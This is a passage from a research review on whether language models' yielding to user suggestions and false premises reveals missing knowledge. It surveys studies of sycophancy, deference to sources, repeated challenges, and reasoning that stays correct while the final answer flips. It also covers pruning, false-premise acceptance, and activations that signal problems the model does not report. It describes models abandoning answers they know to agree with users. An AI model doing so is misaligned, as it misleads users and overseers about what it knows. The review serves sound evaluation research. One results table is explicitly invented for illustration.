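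Two other studies found the same link with different measures of uncertainty. According to *Who Flips?* (2026), models that expressed more uncertainty in their first answers were more likely to change them later. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judge which of two texts was better, then argued for the text each had rejected. The judges reversed 75% of their decisions on the 17 pairs where they had disagreed with each other, and 43% on the 83 pairs where they had agreed. None of their decisions changed when the researchers neutrally asked them to reconsider.

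Together with MUSE, these results make it fairly safe to say that uncertainty makes most models yield more. The increase ranges from zero to about 70 points across models and subjects, so a tester has to measure it for each model and subject before drawing conclusions from individual answers.

### Repeated challenges to reasoning models

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) followed up correct answers from nine reasoning models with eight messages in random order. The messages included doubt, insults, emotional appeals, claims of expertise and wrong suggestions. GPT-OSS abandoned its right answer at some point on 30 of 621 questions (5%), and Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664 (52%). Claude had the highest initial accuracy of the nine, so changing its answers more often does not mean it knew less.

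Models abandoned a right answer in 1,108 cases and later returned to it in 609 of them, although no message had supplied that answer. Some of these returns may have been luck, since the questions had only four options. But the returns suggest that the models often still had the knowledge, just as misled witnesses who recover a detail after a warning must have stored it.

Li and colleagues then tested whether confidence could identify the answers most likely to change. Confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57. Among correct answers, 9.3% changed in the lowest third by confidence, compared with 6.7% in the middle third and 6.2% in the highest. The threshold argument predicts this order, but each third contained only 193 answers, so the lowest and highest thirds had about 18 and 12 changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

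The confidence measure may explain the weak result. It used the probabilities of the words in the model's final statement of its answer, which came after its reasoning. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer by then, so the model appears nearly certain whether the answer is right or wrong. Average confidence was 93.5%, with a standard deviation of only 4.4 points. Repeating the reasoning from the start and comparing the answers would give a better measure, though Althoubi's results suggest that it would still miss errors that the model makes consistently.

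A model's reasoning sometimes shows that it yielded despite having the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found cases where the reasoning stayed correct under repeated pressure while the final answer became wrong. A tester who recorded only the final answer would treat these cases as possible gaps in knowledge.

### How suggestions distort uncertainty estimates

User suggestions can also change the uncertainty measures a tester might use to check the result. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) compared models' answers and confidence with and without a suggestion. When every suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points on factual and reasoning questions, depending on the model, and by 21 to 45 points on predicting how unfinished conversations would end. Those outcomes depend partly on chance,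 and Sicilia and colleagues suspect that this additional, aleatoric uncertainty made the models easier to sway. If so, that is another reason to test knowledge with questions that have one definite answer.

The uncertainty estimates were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better. Suggestions mostly improved the score, but part of the improvement is automatic. If a model is right half the time, an estimate of 50% for every answer scores 0.25. If correct suggestions raise its accuracy to 80%, an estimate of 80% for every answer scores 0.16, although neither estimate helps tell right answers from wrong ones.

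The direction of the effect also depended on how confident users said they were. On the conversation task, estimates got worse when users said they had low confidence and better when they said they had high confidence, as long as users' stated confidence matched how often they were right.

Sicilia and colleagues tried to correct for this. The usual method converts a raw confidence signal Z into a probability P of being right with

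ln[P / (1 − P)] = αZ + β

where α and β come from a small set of examples. Their version, SyRoUP, uses different values of α and β depending on whether the user made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. With well-calibrated users on the conversation task, the share of variation in correctness that token probabilities explained rose from about zero to 5%. That is a real improvement, but most of the variation remains unexplained, so it is safer to measure uncertainty before making any suggestion.

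The model's explanation does little to help readers find the affected answers. Only 1.5% of the explanations that Sicilia and colleagues examined mentioned that the answer depended on the user's suggestion. Human readers also found explanations that followed a wrong suggestion about as convincing as the others.

Different measures of confidence can also differ for the same answer. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence better predicts whether it will keep an answer than whether the answer is right. Tran found that Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose.

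Separately asking Qwen whether its current answer was true gave a more useful result. When Qwen replaced a right answer with the user's wrong one, the probability it gave to its current answer being true fell by 0.85 on average. It adopted the suggestion but rated it unlikely to be true when asked directly, which looks much more like compliance than missing knowledge.

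## Separating missing knowledge from deference and instruction-following

A model may give the wrong answer a user suggests even when it knows the right one. Training may have rewarded agreement, or the model may treat the suggestion as an instruction or as evidence. A tester has to measure these effects before taking yielding as a sign of missing knowledge.

Each explanation for yielding predicts something different. If the model yields to please the user, which would be the closest parallel to what forensic psychologists call compliance, it should yield less when someone else makes the claim or when the user will never see the reply. If it reads "I think it's Saturn" as an instruction to work with Saturn, it should stop yielding once the prompt says that it may disagree. If it treats the claim as evidence, it should yield more to reliable sources, whoever they are. If it yields because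 it lacks knowledge, the same leading sentence should change more answers on questions where it doesn't know the fact than on questions where it does.

### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on exam questions that each model had answered correctly. They added one sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied where the endorsement came from. In some prompts it came from the user ("I believe the answer is…") or an unnamed acquaintance. In others it came from a professor, a textbook, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

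Models followed false claims from every kind of source. They followed claims from credible sources far more often than claims from the user, and claims from the user somewhat more often than claims from the acquaintance. A tendency to please the user can explain only the small difference between the user and the acquaintance.

Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. Suppose a question has ten options and the source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong ones. By the odds formula, the source's claim should get a weight of p / ((1 − p)/9), where p is its accuracy. That gives 2.25, 9 and 81 for the three levels. A model that trusts the 90% figure should therefore give up any answer it considers less than 81 times as likely as the suggested one. Many of those would be answers it knows, so a highly credible source is a poor choice for a test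 of missing knowledge.

In another experiment, a professor and the user each endorsed a different wrong option in the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues swapped the options and the order of the two statements to cancel out any preference for a particular option or position. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. If models yielded mainly to please the user, they should have sided with the user more often.

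Arguments also count as evidence, even when they are wrong. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave models misleading suggestions on probability problems. Relative to its original level, accuracy fell by 11% when the suggestion was a bare wrong answer, by 7% when the researchers added a fallacious justification they had written, and by 34% when the justification came from another model's mistaken solution. A tester who adds a persuasive argument to the suggestion is partly measuring how well the model can find the argument's flaw.

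### Replacing the user with a private grader

To test whether it matters that the user will read the reply, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim increased wrong answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

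Models might have ignored the information about who would see the reply, so the researchers checked that they understood it. They also added a small game in which the best choice depended on the audience. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. The checks make it unlikely that the models missed the difference in audience.

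This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their factual answers according to who would see them. It is weaker evidence against learned deference, because a model trained to agree with users may still do so when no user is present. In both conditions, the models were also told that the user's approval would not affect the score, which may have reduced the incentive to please even when the user could see the reply.

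### Removing weights that support sycophancy

If yielding to users and learning from reliable sources depend on the same parts of a model, reducing one should reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had yielded to the user, then estimated how setting each weight w to zero would affect the yielded response:

predicted change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

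The loss ℓ is higher when the response is less probable, so a large positive value means the weight supports yielding. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-ranked remaining weights to zero, out of billions in each model.

The first row of the table gives the share of correct answers that models abandoned under the user's influence. The other rows give the average shift in log-odds towards an answer endorsed by a reliable source.

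| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Shift towards a wrong answer, model right at first | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Shift towards the right answer, model wrong at first | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Pruning made the models less responsive to reliable sources, including when those sources were right. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect on yielding. The targeted pruning left most other abilities close to their original level.

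The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 39% of the weights selected in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the original set. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, 85% and 70% matched, so the two behaviours rely on some, but not all, of the same weights. Pruning did not consistently reduce flattering feedback or excessive emotional support, which suggests those forms of sycophancy work differently.

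Prompts and other interventions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less likely to follow credible sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in openly available models. A tester therefore can't expect to remove deference without changing how a model otherwise responds to suggestions. After such an intervention, the model may yield less whether or not it knows the answer.

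### What a yield on a correctly answered question shows

The simplest interpretation of the test is that if a model yields, it doesn't know the answer. Each time a model yields on a question whose answer it knows, that counts against this interpretation, and if this happens often, the test is nearly useless.

The adoption rates for Opus and Sonnet show how serious this can be. Opus adopted 21% of suggestions attributed to the user and 27% of those attributed to a credible source, while Sonnet adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly, and half were correct answers to questions it had missed. Even if Sonnet accepted every correct suggestion from the user, it must have accepted the wrong one on at least 56% of the questions it had answered correctly to average 78%.

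If correct answers count as known and wrong ones as unknown, Sonnet's AUROC can be no higher than 0.72 for the user's suggestions and 0.52 for the credible source. For Opus, the limits are 0.71 and 0.77. The real values could be much lower. A more credible source can thus ruin the signal in a model that already yields readily, while a signal remains possible in a model that does not.

However, a correct answer does not prove that the model knew the fact. Shapira and colleagues kept a question if the model's most probable answer was right. They would therefore keep a question where the model gave 40% to the right option and 35% to the suggested one. Even a weak suggestion would change that answer, and the change would correctly indicate weak knowledge. They acknowledge that differences in how firmly models hold their answers could explain part of the correlation between following users and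 following sources.

Weak knowledge cannot explain every case of yielding, though. Yao and colleagues had models answer first, then replied "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option. They looked at the 20% of correct answers with the largest lead over that option. The instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 abandoned all of these answers, and those of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B abandoned nearly all. When the same sentence came before the question, models yielded on only a few percent of their firmest answers.

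Qwen2.5 7B behaved more usefully in the second turn, giving up nearly all of its least firm answers and about a quarter of its firmest. The other results are a reason not to assume that seeing an earlier answer always makes a model more likely to keep that answer, as it did for Gemma 3 12B in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

### Complying with a request that the model could recognise as false

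When a model is asked to write something, following the instruction can hide what it knows. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. They asked five models to write letters warning people about new side effects of a drug under one name and telling them to take it under the other. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that these models could match the names almost perfectly.

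GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. If these requests count as known questions, compliance as a test of missing knowledge would have an AUROC of only 0.5, even for a model that also complied with every request about drugs it did not know.

The researchers then told the models that they could reject the request. GPT-4 rejected 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31. The permission gave them no facts about drugs, so much of their earlier compliance must have come from following the instruction. The two Llama 3 models' behavior hardly changed.

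When the prompt also reminded the models to recall how the names matched, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and correctly explained why. This is weaker evidence of what they knew, because the paper's discussion suggests that the reminder may have stated that the names were equivalent. Llama 3 8B, however, rejected 33 requests without explaining the problem, up from one under the original prompt. A rejection is therefore evidence of knowledge only if the model also identifies the false claim.

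Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of good rejections. On cancer drugs not in the training examples, its rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and 79% of its responses gave the right reason. But the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, so some of the improvement may reflect a greater readiness to refuse.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and writing a letter differs from answering a factual question. A person asked to write a persuasive letter may also do so without believing it. The experiment still strongly supports asking a direct question to test knowledge.

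### How training changes the yield rate

Training can make a model yield more without removing much of its knowledge. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*). The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief.

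About two-thirds of the larger difference was therefore present without any suggestion. Only the extra 3.6 points suggest sycophancy. Scores on a broad test of knowledge stayed about the same in four of the five models, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the change. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise replies instead, error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' rates to 13 points below them, so further training alone is unlikely to have caused the errors.

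When users expressed sadness, the difference between the warm and original models rose to 11.9 points, even when they stated no wrong belief. Testers should keep emotional remarks out of the leading prompt and collect knowledge labels from the same version of the model they test.

Training on human preferences is usually suspected of causing learned deference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that such training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring responses. That condition need not hold for every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models on three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning.

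Studies disagree on how base models respond to challenges. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while instruction-tuned versions abandoned more of them at every level of certainty. Yang and colleagues found that the three base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers, more than the finished models' 43% to 68%. Yang and colleagues used a different method, with rebuttals that included arguments and citations and a second model that graded the written replies. They also had to discard incoherent replies, which were particularly common in base models.

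A base model is therefore a more dependable control when the suggestion comes before the question and the tester can read the option probabilities. Tuned models usually start out more certain, so the tester should also compare the base and tuned versions on answers with similar leads over the other options.

### Seven control conditions

No single control separates missing knowledge from all its rivals. The table sets out what each can rule out.

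| Control | What the tester changes | Result that rules out a rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Control questions | Uses the same leading prompt on questions the model reliably answers | Few yields rule out a general readiness to give way |
| Neutral mention | Names the suggested option without endorsing it | A much smaller effect rules out the mere sight of the option as the main cause |
| Third-party source | Attributes the claim to an unnamed acquaintance | An equal effect rules out deference reserved for the user |
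| Correct suggestion | Suggests the right answer as well as a wrong one | Equal acceptance makes it unlikely that the model recognises the right answer |
| Private grader | Tells the model that the user will not see the reply | An equal effect rules out agreement that depends on the audience |
| Permission to disagree | Invites the model to reject the suggestion or say "I don't know" | Continued yielding makes obedience an unlikely cause |
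| Base version | Gives the same prompt to the model before instruction tuning | An equal effect at equal certainty rules out deference added by later training |

Control questions matter most because they measure the combined effect of all the rival explanations. They should resemble the target questions in subject and format. The other controls help explain why a model fails on the control questions.

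A neutral mention, such as "One of the listed options is X", gives a baseline for the effect of putting an option in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that this mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, an unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as the neutral mention. In second-turn tests, an irrelevant remark can provide a similar baseline. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares a stated opinion and a bare challenge with a neutral filler line.

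Even a mild question can be a strong suggestion. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) compared prompts that began with "Is it X?" to prompts that made no suggestion. On one question, GPT-4.1 nano originally gave the correct option B 63.7% and option C 20.7%. When the user mentioned C, C rose to 98.9% and B fell to 1%. By the odds formula, the mention had a weight of about 300.

Arvin found that correct suggestions raised GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy by up to 14.7 points from 68%, while wrong ones lowered it by up to 15 points. These largest changes mean that the model corrected at least 46% of its errors when given correct suggestions and lost at least 22% of its right answers when given wrong ones. At those minimum rates, using yielding to predict which original answers were wrong gives an AUROC of 0.62, though the model may accept a right answer more easily than a wrong one.

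If a model accepts the right answer to a question when the user suggests it but rejects equally plausible wrong ones, it may have stored the fact without being able to produce it. If it accepts any answer the user suggests to that question but resists suggestions on the control questions, it probably has no basis for choosing between the answers.

Permission to disagree can also introduce errors. Shapira and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B not to be overly agreeable and to check the user's claims. This reduced the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 57.4% to 21.8%, but accuracy on ordinary trivia questions fell from 62.4% to 37.2%. The tester should therefore add any such instruction to the neutral prompt too and check that the model can still answer the control questions.

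An "uncertain" option can also hide what a model knows. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, let three models answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" to questions based on Chinese web searches. When users stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek without reasoning changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "Uncertain". The switches to "Uncertain" don't count as yields, but they also don't show that the model lacked the answer.

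Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning made all three models more likely to switch from an initial "Uncertain" to the user's wrong answer. Qwen switched on 56.1% of the questions it had first answered "Uncertain". A test of missing knowledge needs this kind of switch, although a model choosing at random between "Yes" and "No" would also be wrong half the time. The tester should record wrong answers and expressions of uncertainty separately, and repeat the neutral prompt to measure how often each occurs by chance.

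### One question under all the conditions

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether a model knows which ocean the Diamantina Trench is in. The options are Indian, Pacific, Southern and Atlantic, and the right answer is Indian. The tester uses the Java Trench, also in the Indian Ocean, for the control question because the model always places it correctly.

The table gives invented results for two models. Each entry is the number of times the model answered "Pacific" in 20 separate conversations.

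| Condition | Model A, Java | Model A, Diamantina | Model B, Java | Model B, Diamantina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| "One of the options is the Pacific" | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| "I think it's the Pacific" | 1 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| "Someone else said it's the Pacific" | 1 | 16 | 5 | 15 |
| User's suggestion, private grader | 1 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| User's suggestion, permission to disagree or say "I don't know" | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
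| User's suggestion, base version | 1 | 15 | 2 | 14 |

Model A almost never yields on the Java Trench, so the user's suggestion is too weak to displace an answer it knows. On the Diamantina Trench, the number of "Pacific" answers rises from 6 to 17, and naming the option accounts for only two of the extra 11. The acquaintance, the private grader and the base version all give similar results, so deference to the user in particular probably explains little of the increase.

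The tester then suggests the right answer, and model A answers "Indian" 17 times, compared with 8 under the neutral prompt. It accepts the right and wrong answers equally often, so it shows no sign of recognising the right one. When the tester allows it to say "I don't know", it does so in 13 conversations. Together these results are good evidence that it does not know where the trench is.

Model B yields to the user almost as often on the Java Trench as on the Diamantina Trench. The private grader makes little difference, so the user's presence is not the cause. When Model B is given permission to disagree, its yields on the Java Trench fall from 18 to 2, which suggests that it had treated the user's opinion as something to follow. The base version rarely yields on that question, so the yielding probably came from later training.

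The tester therefore learns almost nothing about what model B knows from the user's suggestion. If the tester started with a 50% chance that the model did not know the Diamantina answer, and the rates in the table were typical of known and unknown questions, one yield to the user would raise that chance only to 53%. A yield to the acquaintance would raise it to 75%, so the tester should use that wording for model B. For model A, a yield to the user would raise the chance to 94%.

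Two questions are too few to estimate these rates, so a real test would need many control questions. Asking the neutral question only once would also be risky, because both models sometimes answer "Indian". A tester who got that answer from model A would label the question as known, then mistake the model's yielding for sycophancy.

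## Questions that take a falsehood for granted

A planted premise is a claim about something other than what the question asks, whereas a user who says "I think it's the Pacific" is suggesting an answer. Anyone who answers "65" to "How old is the king of France?" has accepted that France has a king, although the speaker asked only for an age. Linguists call a claim that a speaker takes for granted a presupposition. They call it accommodation when the listener goes along with the claim, as Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*. In the question about the king, the word "the" introduces the presupposition. Verbs such as "know" and "discover" can do the same, because nobody can know or discover something false.

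Rejecting a planted premise takes more steps than rejecting a suggested answer, which only requires a model to keep ranking its own answer higher. The model has to pick the claim out of the question, compare it with what it has learned, and correct the user before answering or instead of answering. The threshold argument is also much weaker here, because the answer "65" does not compete with the fact that France is a republic, so a model can have high confidence in that fact and still give an age.

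### The Moses illusion

In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark. Büttner (2002) describes this and later experiments in *Moses and the Ark*. In the first experiment, the questions appeared on a computer screen at five-second intervals, and four of them contained a false name. Participants accepted the false name 52.3% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that some questions might be unanswerable.

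The rate fell to 26.5% when participants judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark" as true or false. The illusion disappeared when the statement named Nixon instead of Moses. People therefore check the name, but only roughly. In a later Dutch experiment, participants accepted 29% of false names closely related to the right one and 16% of those less closely related.

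People who answer these questions seem to miss the error, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested the politeness explanation by telling some participants to ignore such errors and others to answer "can't say" when they found one. If people normally notice the error and overlook it, ignoring it on purpose should take an extra step, but the participants who ignored errors were faster and more accurate. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, offered "can't say" as an option on every question, and their 98 students still gave the Moses answer to 49% of the distorted questions.

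Partial matching explains the results better. On this account, people search memory for something that roughly fits the question and stop when they find it. The ark, the animals and a figure from the Old Testament are enough to bring to mind the story of Noah and the number two. Reviewing the relevant facts beforehand hardly helps. In two of Reder and Kusbit's experiments, participants accepted 31% of false premises about facts they had just studied, compared with 35% for other facts.

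Drawing attention to the false name helps much more. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, people accepted 9.2% of false statements when the sentence emphasised the wrong name ("It was Moses who…") and 34.1% when it emphasised another word. Paying students for correct answers made less difference. Those who could earn up to €12 gave the Moses answer to 8.1 of 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.6 for those who earned no bonus.

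Some methods of reducing the illusion make people object more readily to any question. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz printed the questions in a hard-to-read font. Participants made fewer Moses errors, but they also gave fewer correct answers to an undistorted question. A tester who counted only the rejected premises would have missed the drop in correct answers.

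Speckmann and Unkelbach also measured how much the illusion depends on missing knowledge. After 200 online participants finished the trivia questions, the researchers asked them directly about each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. Participants knew 73% of the answers. They had given the Moses answer to 54% of all distorted questions, and to 52% of those where they knew the relevant fact.

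These figures imply that they accepted the false premise about 60% of the time when they did not know the fact, so acceptance predicts missing knowledge with an AUROC of only about 0.54. If a tester had taken every accepted premise as a sign of missing knowledge, about 70% of those conclusions would have been wrong. Knowledge still has some effect, since other researchers have found that experts fall for the illusion less often in their own field.

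### How language models respond to planted premises

Lachenmaier and colleagues asked three models about German parties' positions in the 2024 European election. For each position, they asked one direct question whose correct answer was yes, one whose correct answer was no, and several loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the truth. One loaded question was whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the party in fact supports.

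| Model | Direct, right answer yes | Direct, right answer no | Loaded, premise accepted | Loaded, unclear | Loaded, premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

The first two columns show correct answers, and the other three show how the models responded to the loaded questions. The researchers asked each question three times, which gave six direct answers for each position, and used these to measure knowledge.

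Whether GPT-4o accepted a false premise depended heavily on how many of its six direct answers were right. When at most one was right, it accepted the premise all three times on 85% of the loaded questions. When all six were right, it rejected the premise all three times on 53%. Acceptance is therefore a real signal of what the model does not know, although GPT-4o still failed to reject the premise consistently on nearly half of the questions about positions it seemed to know.

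Mistral showed no such pattern. It accepted the premise every time on 27% of the questions it knew least about and on 33% of those it knew best, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.47. When asked directly, it was right far more often if the correct answer was yes, which suggests that it avoids saying no and so accepts false premises whether or not it knows they are false.

Newer models that reason before answering do somewhat better. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, wrote prompts about some 13,000 claims at five strengths of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. With reasoning switched on, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the greatest strength. The two strongest forms ask the model to write something, so part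 of that increase probably comes from following instructions, as with the letters about drug names.

The researchers also read the reasoning behind 240 responses in which two openly available models had supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of these cases, but the responses tended to be confident and persuasive. A tester who reads only the response may therefore miss doubt that appears in the reasoning.

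### Problems that a model registers but does not report

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, looked for signs of a false premise outside the model's reply. The questions came from CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE rest on a false presupposition. Wagner gave five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters 500 of these questions and 500 sound ones, and measured how well various signals separated the two kinds.

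| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| Asking whether it can answer the question correctly | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Asking whether the answer it gave is right | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Asking whether the question rests on a false premise | 0.64 to 0.67 on four models, 0.43 on Qwen2.5 3B |
| A classifier that sees only the words of the question | 0.59 |
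| Classifiers that read the model's activations | 0.69 to 0.78 |

The models' confidence barely distinguished questions with a false premise from sound ones, because they answered both equally fluently. Asking the models about the premise worked better, but they still classified most questions as sound. Qwen2.5 7B assigned an average probability of 0.93 to sound questions having no false premise, and 0.84 to questions that did have one.

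The activations contained more information about the false premises than the models reported when asked. The wording of the questions explains only part of this, since a classifier given only the wording scored 0.59. A model's activations can thus indicate that a premise is false even when the model answers as if it were true. However, the signal is moderate, and a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it answers. These AUROCs also measure how well each signal detects false premises, not missing knowledge.

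Telling models to look for false assumptions mostly made them more likely to object to questions, whether or not their premises were false, as the hard-to-read font had done. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions, and Qwen2.5 7B objected to 76% and 78%. Objections identified false premises with an AUROC of 0.59 for Llama and 0.49 for Qwen.

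When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions where the activations suggested a problem, Llama objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. The AUROC rose to 0.64. Without the instruction, Llama objected to none of the false premises, but that prompt asked for an answer "in a few words", which leaves little room for a correction.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found a wider gap between what a model knows and what it says. They matched 25 well-known facts with falsehoods and put each falsehood to Minerva 7B, an Italian model, in five ways, for a total of 125 prompts. Minerva answered 29 of them wrongly. Eighteen of those errors came from questions that presupposed the falsehood, such as one about the number of inhabitants in "London, capital of France". Claiming that everyone agreed with the falsehood caused four errors,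 citing an invented source and stating the false premise openly caused three each, and a leading question caused one.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of presupposition, because most of the questions that presuppose the false claim ask about something else, such as the population of London, whereas the other four kinds of prompt ask for the fact itself. The difference may therefore come more from what the question asks about than from how the prompt words the falsehood.

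Either way, the result counts against using acceptance of false premises as a test of missing knowledge. Minerva was right about 24 of the 25 facts when it faced the leading question, so it knew nearly all of them, yet it accepted 72% of the planted premises. Even if it had accepted every planted premise about facts it did not know, the AUROC would have been at most about 0.65.

Davide and Collovà then converted the activations in Minerva's later layers into scores for each token in its vocabulary. In 25 of the 29 errors, the right name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. This alone is weak evidence that the model had detected the error, because "Paris" may score highly whenever a prompt mentions France.

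A second step gives better evidence: the researchers removed the component of the activations that corresponded to the false name and had Minerva answer again. It gave the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases, compared with none when they removed a random component of the same size. This suggests that in at least some cases, the false name in the prompt had kept the model from giving a right answer it had available. The experiment covers only one model, and three of the 25 answers got worse.

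### Errors that another wording corrects

Psychologists also call the Moses illusion a semantic illusion. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use that term for a confident wrong answer to a question the model gets right under some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting. If no variation produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. Testing with about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as testing with 30.

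They applied this to ordinary factual questions, without planted premises, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the errors, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and in 2% the model expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% of errors and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. Under at least one of the wordings, then, many apparent confabulations came from models that could express doubt if the prompt invited it.

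The confabulation rate is an upper limit on how much knowledge the model cannot access, because testing more paraphrases can only reclassify confabulations as semantic illusions. But an error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one paraphrase correctly, which is too lenient for a test of missing knowledge. A model that guesses and is right one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, which is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

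The distinction still has some practical value. Methods that use uncertainty to find and correct errors fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations.

### Invented answers about things that do not exist

Some false premises leave a question with no true answer, as when it asks about a property of something that does not exist. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, put 110 questions with false premises to the small model that Apple provides to app developers to run on users' devices. It confidently made up answers to 69.1% of them, compared with 7.3% to 26.4% for three other small models. Apple's model declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it was not answering or refusing at random.

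On factual questions, the model reported an average confidence of 98.8%, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). A classifier that used 15 visible features of the reply, such as its length and hedging, reached only 0.55.

Repeating the question worked much better. Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and had the system abstain if the answers disagreed. On 76 questions with false premises, this cut the rate of confidently invented answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. But under the same rule, the system answered only 28% of ordinary factual questions, though with 83% accuracy instead of 43%.

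Checking whether a model's answers vary between samples is unlikely to reveal that it missed the false premise in "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" A model that overlooks the wrong name will probably answer "two" every time, as it would if the question named Noah. Stable answers therefore don't show that a model has noticed the premise or that the premise is true.

The audit does not show whether Apple's model lacked the relevant knowledge. It may have had no information about the things in the questions, or it may have been able to say, if asked, that they did not exist. A tester has to ask about the premise separately to distinguish these cases.

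### Asking about the premise afterwards

The follow-up question should be easier than the general check that Wagner used. "Does this question rest on a false premise?" requires the model to find the premise and judge it, whereas "Who took the animals onto the ark?" requires only the fact. After a model accepts a planted premise, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Turn the premise into an open question that leaves out the false detail.
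2. Ask it about ten times, each time in a new conversation, using several neutral wordings.
3. If only a yes-or-no question will do, ask one version to which the right answer is yes and another to which it is no.
4. Put the original question again with a true premise, to check that the model can answer it and does not object to sound questions.

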